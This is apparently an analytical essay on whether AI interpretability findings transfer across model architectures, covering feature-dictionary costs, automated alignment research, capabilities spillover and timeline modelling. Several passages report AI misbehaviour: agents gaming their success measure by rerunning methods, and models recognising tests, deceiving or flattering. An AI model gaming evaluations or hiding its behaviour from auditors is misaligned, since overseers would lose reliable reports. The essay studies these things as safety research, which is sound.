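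Researchers can also try to predict which safety methods will work on future models. Nanda's team considers the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available guides to stopping future models from recognising tests. This kind of prediction is less ambitious, since it requires only that methods that work on today's models also work on later ones.

### Skills and the turn to practical tasks

The value of training researchers depends least on whether findings transfer. Someone who has learned to design a careful patching experiment can use that skill on any network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the skills and tools of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems, such as working out why a model misbehaved, but acknowledges that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability. Segerie found that interpretability attracted students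 to his courses, yet he thought too many junior researchers were working on it. If they could have learned the same skills on a more urgent problem, only part of the value of their training counts in favour of interpretability.

Nanda's team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. It now starts with a problem relevant to the safety of future AI, chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It spent about six months making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned much more by testing them on specific tasks.

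The change means that less depends on particular findings. The team says that most insights about models far from future systems are not directly useful for safety and are valuable mainly for showing which methods work. For example, researchers it supervised found features that indicate whether a language model recognises a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or decline to answer simple questions about familiar ones. The team values this mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal something unexpected. On this view, if a future model lacked these features, the finding would be less useful but would keep its main value.

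The team also considers the possibility that advanced AI will be very different from current language models. It concedes that much of what interpretability researchers do "doesn't transfer well", and suggests that people worried about this should study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition. But it expects dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's if they arrive soon. Even if they are not, it thinks studying the best current models is a reasonable strategy because researchers can adapt as models change.

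One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton, for example, could hardly have explained in advance how mechanics would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already favour it too much. Its members disagree about how much of it to do.

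The history of image networks partly supports the commenter. Superposition and circuits came from open-ended research and have outlasted nearly everything else from that period, but the same kind of research also produced the atlases that nobody can use on a language model. Practical work on current models can be useful immediately, as with Sonnet 4.5, but if its methods depend on a quirk of those models, little of it may still apply after the next change in architecture.

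### What it costs to rebuild feature dictionaries

If dictionaries do not transfer, researchers can train new ones, normally one per layer, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

A small research group can afford to train a limited set of autoencoders. Wang and colleagues trained 36 for the diffusion model Dream-7B, with six sparsity settings at each of six layers, using 150 million tokens of text and two A800 graphics processors. Each autoencoder takes up 449 megabytes, so the whole set needs about 16 gigabytes. The team used the same number of tokens and the same hardware for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, so changing how the model generates text did not make the autoencoders noticeably more expensive.

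Full coverage takes far more computation and storage. For Gemma Scope, its set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 percent as much computation as it had taken to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and stored about 20 petabytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the next version, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models and required about 110 petabytes of storage and the training of more than a trillion parameters. According to the technical page *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the Gemma 3 models come in five sizes, each with a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. These ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many parameters as the models they analyse.

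A short calculation shows where the petabytes come from. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each. One vector takes up 8 KiB. Saving one vector per layer for 4 billion tokens then requires

4 × 10⁹ × 32 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 1.05 petabytes

Recording three places in each layer triples this.

Researchers can reduce this storage requirement. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studied how many different activations an autoencoder needs when the total amount of training is fixed. Beyond a certain point, reusing stored activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality, which would reduce the 1.05 petabytes to between 16 and 131 terabytes. The experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which are both transformers.

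An autoencoder trained on one model can also reduce the computation needed to train one for another model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits a simple map, called a stitch, between the activations of a small model and those of a larger one from the same family. It uses the stitch to translate the small model's autoencoder, then continues training the result on the larger model. Reaching a high level of accuracy this way took 30 to 50 percent less computation than starting from random weights, including the computation used to fit the stitch. The experiments paired models within the Pythia and GPT-2 families, so they don't show whether the savings would survive a change of architecture. An obvious test would be to try the same method from Pythia to Mamba.

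Most of the work of rebuilding interpretability tools for a new model would be needed even if the architecture stayed the same. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are both transformers, but Google DeepMind still had to train new autoencoders for Gemma 3. The loss from a new architecture is only the extra work, such as deciding which activations to record and checking that the results are meaningful.

For recurrent states, the extra storage could be large. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B has a state of 1 MiB, which is 128 times the size of the 8 KiB vector in the calculation above. Saving the state after each of 4 billion tokens in all 24 recurrent layers would take about 100 petabytes, nearly as much as all of Gemma Scope 2. Researchers could save the state at only a small sample of tokens, or record only what each layer reads from it. Both would take much less storage, but could miss information that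 the model stores and uses later.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. Google released the first Gemma Scope about a month after the larger Gemma 2 models, but Gemma Scope 2 came nine months after Gemma 3. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in just over three months, so dictionaries released nine months after Kimi K3 would have arrived after its successor. These dates don't show how quickly a developer could build dictionaries if it made them a priority, and developers can start before they release a model. But a dictionary can only inform a release decision if it is ready before the decision is made.

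### Can automated researchers reduce the cost?

A failure to transfer would matter less if AI systems could rebuild the lost findings. The closest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

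Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and shared their results. Their score was based on how much of the gap to perfect performance they closed. Raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, closed half the gap. Failing to improve on any one of several benchmarks reduced the overall score to zero.

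For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven faults on which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea. However, the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

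An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, and the same number of human hours would cost $36,000. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors used for training and testing.

The study is encouraging for repairs on new architectures. The target model for three of the ten faults was Qwen3.5-2B, which has mostly recurrent layers, and the agents improved it as well as the transformers used for the other seven. Chen and colleagues did not set out to compare architectures, but there is little reason to expect methods that train a model on better answers to depend on the type of layers it has. Interpretability did contribute to some repairs. For example, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction to make models resist harmful requests.

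In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. Developers could fit a repair of this length into the schedule for a new model.

But the agents did not build feature dictionaries, and cheaper labour would reduce only part of the cost of building one. A dictionary would need the same computation and storage unless the agents found a more efficient way to train it. They could help by choosing which activations to record, comparing settings and checking labels.

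The agents would also need a good measure of success. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but Nanda's team spent months reducing it without learning whether the dictionaries were useful. Agents could repeat that mistake much faster. A better test would be to hide a goal in a model with the new architecture and see whether the dictionary helps someone find it. The agents might also try to game the measure. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

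Chen and colleagues warn that the agents have no benchmark to work on when faults are unknown or rare. Someone has to discover such a fault before an agent can be asked to fix it, and Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders most useful for this kind of discovery.

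## How far do interpretability findings speed up AI capabilities, and do those gains transfer?

Interpretability research can help people build more capable models as well as safer ones. The best-documented case began with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Researchers described these heads in transformers in 2021 and 2022, and by the end of 2022 another team had used their findings to design a layer without attention.

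### From induction heads to H3

At the time, state space models predicted text noticeably worse than transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find which ability these models lacked. In the first, named after induction heads, a special marker appears among random letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed the marker the first time. The second, associative recall, is the earlier retrieval task with letters and numbers. They chose these tests because Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that the ability to do variants of them accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

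The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs, and H3 is the layer that Fu and colleagues designed in response.

| Layer | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different parts of the text. H3 has a part for each. Like attention, it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* at every position. In the simplest case, its output is

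*y*ₜ = *q*ₜ(*k*₁*v*₂ + *k*₂*v*₃ + … + *k*ₜ₋₁*v*ₜ)

One state space component delays the keys by one position, which pairs each value with the previous token's key. A second component keeps a running total.

For example, one part of the layer might handle only the letter C in the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C. Its *q* and *k* are 1 at every C and 0 everywhere else. The delayed key is 1 only at the token 3, so the running total contains only the value for 3. At the final C, the query is 1, so the layer outputs 3. Fu and colleagues wrote out weights that solve the task this way, with a separate part of the layer for each key.

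In a single H3 layer, the delay replaces the transformer's previous-token head, and the multiplication by the query replaces its induction head. On ordinary web text, an H3 model with about 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 or more for the older state space designs.

Interpretability contributed less to the layer itself than this story suggests. Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues for the tests, but they took the layer's multiplications from linear attention. The associative recall test also existed before anyone had described an induction head, since Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks for it. Interpretability research gave them a reason to believe that passing this test would matter for language.

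### Later designs and a harder test

The paper on the next design, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), credited interpretability more openly, describing its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". The Hyena layer generalises H3 by alternating long convolutions with multiplications as many times as the designer likes. The paper reports that a 335-million-parameter Hyena model matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation.

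The tests turned out to be too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models, including H3, Hyena and a strong transformer baseline. (This Stanford group is not the one that compared retrieval in seven architectures.) At about 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07, worse than the transformer's 9.44.

On average, 82 percent of the gap between the convolutional models and the transformers came from 6.4 percent of tokens. These tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text but was not common in the training data, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice". A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

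H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests because those tests had one query per sequence, always at the same position, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances and from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test with several queries per sequence. They also found that a convolutional model could beat the transformer by using an operation that adapted to repeated pairs, such as attention restricted to those pairs, in fewer than a tenth of its layers.

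The harder test then guided the design of another layer, Based. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that linear attention alone struggled with recall, and suspected that it was too imprecise to shift and compare neighbouring tokens. The version of Based they trained as a language model adds ordinary attention over a window of only 64 tokens. With 1.3 billion parameters, it scored about 6 percentage points higher than Mamba on three tasks that require finding information in a text. A comparable transformer scored 22 points higher than Based.

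Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to both H3 and Based. The H3 paper supports this. The connection to Based is less direct, because Based takes its recall test from *Zoology*, which cites interpretability research for the claim that recall predicts how well a model learns from its prompt. The design of Based also relied on a proof that a recurrent model's state must grow with the length of the sequence to solve the test exactly, which comes from communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

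### Description and design

The transformer account of induction does not match H3's components, since H3 has no attention heads and needs one layer instead of two. The account was still useful to Fu and colleagues because they only needed to know what the mechanism does. They could build a different component to do the same thing and then measure whether it worked.

An interpretability finding can lose much of its value for auditing in a new architecture but remain useful for design. A safety researcher auditing a finished model has to find out what that model does, and a wrong account of its parts can lead to wrong conclusions. H3 is an example of the value for design, because knowledge about transformers helped researchers build this alternative to them. This weakens the argument that a change of architecture limits capabilities spillover.

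A finding can also transfer between architectures without speeding up capabilities. Pythia and Mamba both have features for an opening parenthesis, but knowing this gives a designer no obvious way to improve either model.

The H3 case may also weaken the evidence for universality. Mamba's short convolution links neighbouring tokens, much as H3's delay does, and Tri Dao, an H3 lead author, later developed Mamba with Albert Gu. If designers kept such a part because it helps with recall, finding induction in Mamba is weaker evidence that architectures arrive at it independently. However, Mamba models without the convolution also learned induction on the artificial grammar task, though they needed two layers to do it, an arrangement no designer had built in.

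### How large were the gains?

H3's advantage nearly disappeared when Fu and colleagues added attention. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on web text for models of about 125 million parameters. The transformer scored 20.6.

| Recurrent layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 lowered perplexity by 3.0 in a model without attention, but by only 0.2 in a model with two attention layers, presumably because those layers could already do the recall that H3 was designed for. Most recent large models with recurrent layers also use attention, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much the insight behind H3 helps today, although it comes from one small experiment.

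Making a model larger often helped more. In the Based experiments, increasing a transformer from 360 million to 1.3 billion parameters lowered perplexity from 8.39 to 7.26. At the larger size, Based scored 7.43 and Mamba 7.48. Based generated text about 24 times as fast as the transformer in one test, but that advantage comes from its small memory and code written for particular graphics processors.

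If we assume, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given quality every year, Hyena's 20 percent saving equals about four months of general progress. That may overstate the gain, since Hyena trailed the stronger transformer in *Zoology* while using about the same computation per token at the smallest model size in the main comparison.

These figures measure whole designs, so they are closer to an upper limit on interpretability's contribution than an estimate of it. Nobody has repeated the design process without knowledge of induction heads. A team with the 2016 recall test might have built something similar a little later without that knowledge.

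### Other examples of spillover

Potts lists several more cases in which he believes that analysis improved models:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing a network's decisions back to the image to find a better image classifier.
- Work on register tokens, extra positions that give a vision transformer somewhere to store information, improved those models.
- Studies of attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain, led to improvements in transformers.
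- Research on how transformers represent word order led to positional encodings that made very long texts possible.

Potts does not measure how much interpretability contributed to any of these. He also defines interpretability broadly, counting informal analysis by people whose main aim was to improve a model. By that definition, spillover is common and sometimes large. But developers would do most of this analysis anyway, so we can infer little from it about the effect of research done for safety.

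The gains from better positional encodings have only partly carried over to new architectures, since the Qwen Team's hybrid still uses RoPE but Kimi K3 has no positional encoding. Findings about attention sinks are likewise directly useful only in layers that still use attention.

### A bottleneck in Mamba

A more recent case began with Mamba-130M, a recurrent model. Mohan and colleagues looked for a layer that limited the rest of the network. They split the model's parameters into components that are each active only some of the time, then measured how evenly each layer used them. Layer 20 stood out, and disabling it changed the model's predictions far more than disabling either neighbouring layer did.

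Within that layer, the researchers selected 668 of 768 directions in activation space whose values varied strongly with the updates to the recurrent state. They set each direction to zero and measured the effect on next-token accuracy. For 435 directions, accuracy fell by at least 2 percent, and they multiplied these by 5. Another 155 had little effect when removed, and they multiplied these by 2, leaving the weights unchanged. After choosing these settings on general text, they applied the same procedure to other recurrent models. They report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks.

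This is a practical gain from interpretability, if the figure holds up. The procedure transferred between recurrent designs, although each model needed its own settings and some did not improve. It relies on the implicit attention matrix, which researchers had developed to apply ideas about transformers to Mamba. When analysis methods transfer to a new architecture, they can also speed up capabilities there.

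The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. For Mamba alone, Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.32 percent and a "biggest" improvement of 17.5 percent. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the two figures may use different scales. They report the largest improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in a separate comparison on that test, the model scored 72.5 percent both with and without the intervention.

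The diagnosis is also less precise than "bottleneck" implies, because the intervention amplifies 590 of 768 directions. The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the average score rose from 72.6 to 78.3 percent in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, but only from 85.1 to 86.8 percent in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which improved more. On questions about long texts, for example, the smallest version scored 82.0 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for the original. However, they made seven changes at once, including adding sparse attention, and did not test them separately, so the improvement does not show that they correctly identified the cause of Mamba's problems.

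### Olah's bet on understanding

In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, accepted that such research would probably speed up AI to some degree. A developer learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the model's error rose or fell, but looking inside the model could show what to change. For instance, his team found that the neurons for curved surfaces in the image network InceptionV1 were clustered in one place, which suggested adding more neurons there.

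Meanwhile, someone else had added layers and tried a dozen other changes without any such analysis, and got much better results. Olah concluded that understanding would have to improve a lot before it could compete with trial and error. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it began to speed up capabilities.

He also thought that the acceleration would have a compensating benefit for safety. If people who understand their models can build better ones, other developers will copy them, and the field will move towards deliberate design. Developers would then be more likely to notice how their models could fail. If trial and error still produces better models, this benefit won't appear, but interpretability won't speed up capabilities much either, and it can still help people audit models.

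One objection is that partial understanding could be worse than none, because it might make a model much more capable without being enough to make it safe. Another is that knowing what a particular trained model has learned mainly helps safety, while knowing why an architecture works well mainly helps capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. Machine learning researchers had told him that they would care about interpretability if it gave them concrete ways to improve their models, which is also when it would start to help capabilities.

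H3 and Based are small examples of the deliberate design Olah hoped for. In both cases, researchers identified a specific weakness in recall, built a part to correct it, and tested the result. But recall has little to do with whether a model deceives people. The new layers were not easier to audit either, since a recurrent state has no separate record of each token. Olah expected the harm and the benefit to come together, but these designs improved capabilities without making models much safer.

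Trial and error has also remained important. The Qwen Team, for example, compared complete models without isolating why its hybrid won.

### Should researchers publish their findings?

H3 worried some people in AI safety because it was an actual example of interpretability research advancing capabilities, which had been a theoretical concern. Nate Soares argued in 2023 for keeping some interpretability results private. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about H3, calls the risk of advancing capabilities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. It suggests learning from military researchers, who share results among themselves without making them public. But the post also says that interpretability is probably crucial for alignment and that publication greatly speeds up progress, and it ends undecided.

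Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, also writing in 2023, proposed weighing publication case by case. A participant in the discussion behind their essay said H3 was one reason they wrote it. Commenting on the case study, this person did not think H3 should change many minds. Other papers had credited interpretability for improvements, but as far as the commenter knew, none of those improvements had contributed to a leading model or kept its advantage at larger scale. This fits what Rich Sutton called the Bitter Lesson, that simple methods with more computation tend to beat designs built on human knowledge. The commenter added that because so few improvements last, past failures are weak evidence about the next one, which could be large.

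Another commenter replied that interpretability had produced just as few advances in alignment. More people work on capabilities, and their problems are easier, so they are likely to make more use of any general discovery. The commenter recommended studying narrower questions whose results would mostly help alignment, such as how models represent values.

There are two good answers to this. First, if capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may add little. Alignment researchers have hardly any, so a single workable method could be very valuable to them. Second, narrow research can miss dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Neither answer shows that the benefits are larger, but both are reasons why counting papers on each side cannot settle the question.

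One critic of restrictions on sharing interpretability research thought that the work was still far from being dangerous and that restrictions would harm a young field. Interpretability tools also improve when outsiders use them and find their faults.

Withholding the work on induction heads would probably have delayed H3 rather than prevented it, because the recall test was already public. It would also have been hard to know in advance which paper to withhold. A feature dictionary for one model is of little use to the designer of another. An account of how models learn from their prompts is much more useful to a designer, but it is also among the findings that most help safety researchers study a new architecture. A case-by-case policy would therefore be harder to apply to the more important findings.

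H3 has since fallen behind. In the Based experiments, an H3 model with about 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 10.60, compared with 8.64 for Mamba. But the case study also described this type of architecture as unlikely to become state of the art. That prediction has held up less well, since Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 both use recurrent layers for most of their depth. These layers derive largely from linear attention and the delta rule, and no one has measured how much the study of induction contributed to them. Some influence is plausible, but this is not strong evidence that interpretability produced today's hybrids.

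Open publication is still common. Google DeepMind publicly released Gemma Scope 2. In August 2025, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to discuss the field's next five years. Some groups may keep results private, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Interpretability researchers have also faced some pressure to improve models. In a paper written for that meeting, Potts reported that colleagues often dismiss interpretability because it has not improved models enough. He urged the field to produce more improvements and to rely less on AI safety as its purpose. He could not name a clear safety success at the time. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its training and instructions. No analysis of the model's internals is publicly known to have played a part.

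## How does the length of AI timelines change the balance?

The timeline is the time until the arrival of AI systems that could do very large harm. If such a system arrives in two years, it will probably resemble the models that researchers study now. If it takes fifteen, developers may have changed architecture more than once, and much of today's interpretability knowledge could be out of date. A longer timeline therefore lowers the safety value of current interpretability findings. Whether the research still does more good than harm depends on whether the harm from capabilities spillover shrinks too.

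### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are assumptions for the sake of illustration, since nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose a body of interpretability research has a safety value *S* of 10 if the dangerous system has today's architecture, and that spillover from the same research does harm *C* of 4 in the same units. Changes of architecture happen at random, at an average rate of 0.15 a year. The chance that none happens within *T* years is then e^(−0.15*T*), which is 74 percent for two years and 11 percent for fifteen. If there is a change, a share *s* of the safety value survives it. The expected share that remains after *T* years is

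*r* = e^(−0.15*T*) + (1 − e^(−0.15*T*))*s*

The first term covers futures without a change, in which the findings keep their full value, and the second covers futures with one. With *s* = 0.1, *r* is about 0.77 after two years and 0.19 after fifteen.

A rate of 0.15 means one change every six or seven years. That is plausible, since the transformer dates from 2017 and hybrids reached main product lines in 2026, but one interval is a poor basis for an average. The right value of *s* depends on the kind of knowledge. A share of 0.1 might suit findings about particular components, while probes and steering vectors, as methods, have kept much more of their value on recurrent models.

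The harm might shrink in proportion to the benefit, for example if developers and safety researchers both need the same account of attention heads. The net value is then (10 − 4)*r*, which falls over time but never becomes negative.

The harm might instead be permanent. A developer could use a finding this year to build a better model, attract more investment with it, and so make every later system arrive sooner. A change of architecture would not undo that speedup, so in that case the net value is 10*r* − 4.

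A third possibility is that the early speed-up partly fades when developers abandon the architecture it helped. If a share *u* of the speed-up survives a change, we can calculate the remaining harm with the same formula, using *u* in place of *s*. The last column of the table assumes *u* = 0.3, and all three columns assume *s* = 0.1.

| Years until the dangerous system | Net value if the harm ages like the benefit | Net value if the harm is permanent | Net value if the harm partly fades |
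|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| 5 | +3.2 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| 10 | +1.8 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| 15 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

The net value reaches zero after about 7.3 years if the harm is permanent, and after about 23 years if the harm partly fades. The timeline can therefore determine whether the net value is positive or negative, but only if the harm outlasts the benefit.

After many years, the benefit approaches 10*s* and the harm approaches 4*u*, so the balance eventually turns negative if the harm lasts more than 2.5 times as long as the benefit (*u* > 2.5*s*). The harm could last that long, since the account of induction in transformers was still useful for designing H3, a layer without attention. But H3's advantage nearly vanished once the model also had attention layers, which suggests that speed-ups can fade too.

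If enough of the safety value survives, even permanent harm never outweighs the benefit. With these numbers, the balance stays positive at any date if *s* is at least 0.4, the ratio of *C* to *S*. At *s* = 0.3, the balance turns negative after 13 years.

The formula treats *s* as a core that survives every change, however many there are. If each change instead removed 90 percent of what was left, the expected share would be e^(−0.15(1 − *s*)*T*), and the break-even point with permanent harm would move only from 7.3 to 6.8 years. The definition of a change also matters less in this second version, because frequent small changes that each remove about a quarter of the remaining value, one every two years, have the same effect as rare changes that remove nearly all of it.

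### The time since the last change

The model tracks findings that exist today, but researchers will keep working after an architecture changes. Whether their tools are ready in time depends on how long before the dangerous system arrives the last change happens. If developers settle on a new architecture in 2030 and the dangerous system arrives in 2040, researchers have ten years to study the architecture, but they have only one year if the change comes in 2039.

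Suppose researchers need nine months to rebuild their tools, which is how long Google DeepMind took to release feature dictionaries for Gemma 3. With 0.15 changes a year, the chance that the last change falls within nine months of the dangerous system is

1 − e^(−0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 11 percent

If rebuilding takes two years, the chance is 26 percent. This chance does not depend on *T* as long as the system is further away than the rebuilding time. A long timeline therefore makes today's findings less valuable without making the field less prepared.

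The two calculations suit different decisions. A funder deciding whether to support a study of one current model should consider how long its results will stay useful. Anyone asking whether auditors will have working tools should consider the last architecture change and how quickly researchers can rebuild the tools after it.

The 11 percent figure may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that the date of the last architecture change is unrelated to the date of the dangerous system. A new architecture might be the reason a system becomes dangerous. The system would then arrive soon after the change, when researchers know least about the new architecture.

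Automated research could also change this calculation, since AI systems could help developers find new architectures and safety researchers rebuild their tools. If architectural change and rebuilding both become twice as fast, the rate of change rises to 0.3 a year and the rebuilding time falls to four and a half months, so the chance of being caught without tools remains 11 percent. If architectural change becomes four times as fast but rebuilding only twice as fast, the chance rises to 20 percent.

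Rebuilding interpretability tools could well take longer than developing a new architecture. An agent that searches for a better architecture has a clear measure of success, such as how well the model predicts text, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a feature dictionary is useful. However, developers have to test a promising architecture in large, expensive training runs, which automation may not speed up much.

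Faster research also makes a short timeline less likely to end with a familiar architecture. At 0.6 architectural changes a year, two years bring as much change as eight years at 0.15. At the higher rate, the balance with permanent harm turns negative after about 1.8 years instead of 7.3.

### How soon do forecasters expect such systems?

The most recent forecast, which is also the shortest, comes from members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

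Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. The new forecast is fragile because it depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company.

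The group's earlier forecasts show how fast its views have moved. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is a lower milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to estimate its date. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making software engineers twice as productive, that the gain (the factor minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

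log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This method gives a date around May 2028. Two others, one based on revenue and one on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead was more cautious and put the chance at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technology allows.

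Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus give a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Their median for a weaker standard of general AI is September 2027. They expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years.

The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave 2047.

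The definition explains some of the delay. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could become dangerous long before it meets that standard, for example if it is excellent at hacking but mediocre at accounting.

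These experts may also be underestimating progress. They expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. By May 8, before the survey had closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic. Experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight, though people who misjudged the past 18 months could still be right about obstacles that appear later.

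In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. His definition comes closest to the dangerous system in the model.

The table enters the central forecasts into the model, counting years from 2026 and again using *s* = 0.1.

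| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Net value if the harm ages like the benefit | Net value if the harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2030 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | +0.7 | −2.8 |

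If the harm is permanent, informed people's forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point.

### Using the whole range of dates

Even a correct median timeline can give the wrong answer. Suppose the harm is permanent and the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 15. The average wait is 8.5 years, and the net value at that date is −0.5. But the net value is +3.7 at 2 years and −2.1 at 15, which average to +0.8. The second calculation is correct because the research has to be useful whenever the system arrives, and neither case has a wait of 8.5 years.

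The two answers differ because findings lose most of their value in the first years. Scenarios where advanced AI arrives early therefore raise the average more than late scenarios lower it. Someone whose median timeline is long but who sees a fair chance of early arrival could have good reason to support work on current models.

Ord argues that most people should plan with such a spread in mind. Experts who have studied the same evidence disagree widely, and many give wide ranges themselves. In March, for example, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top human experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval extended beyond 2050. His November forecast is much earlier, but it came after one new estimate, and another could make it later again.

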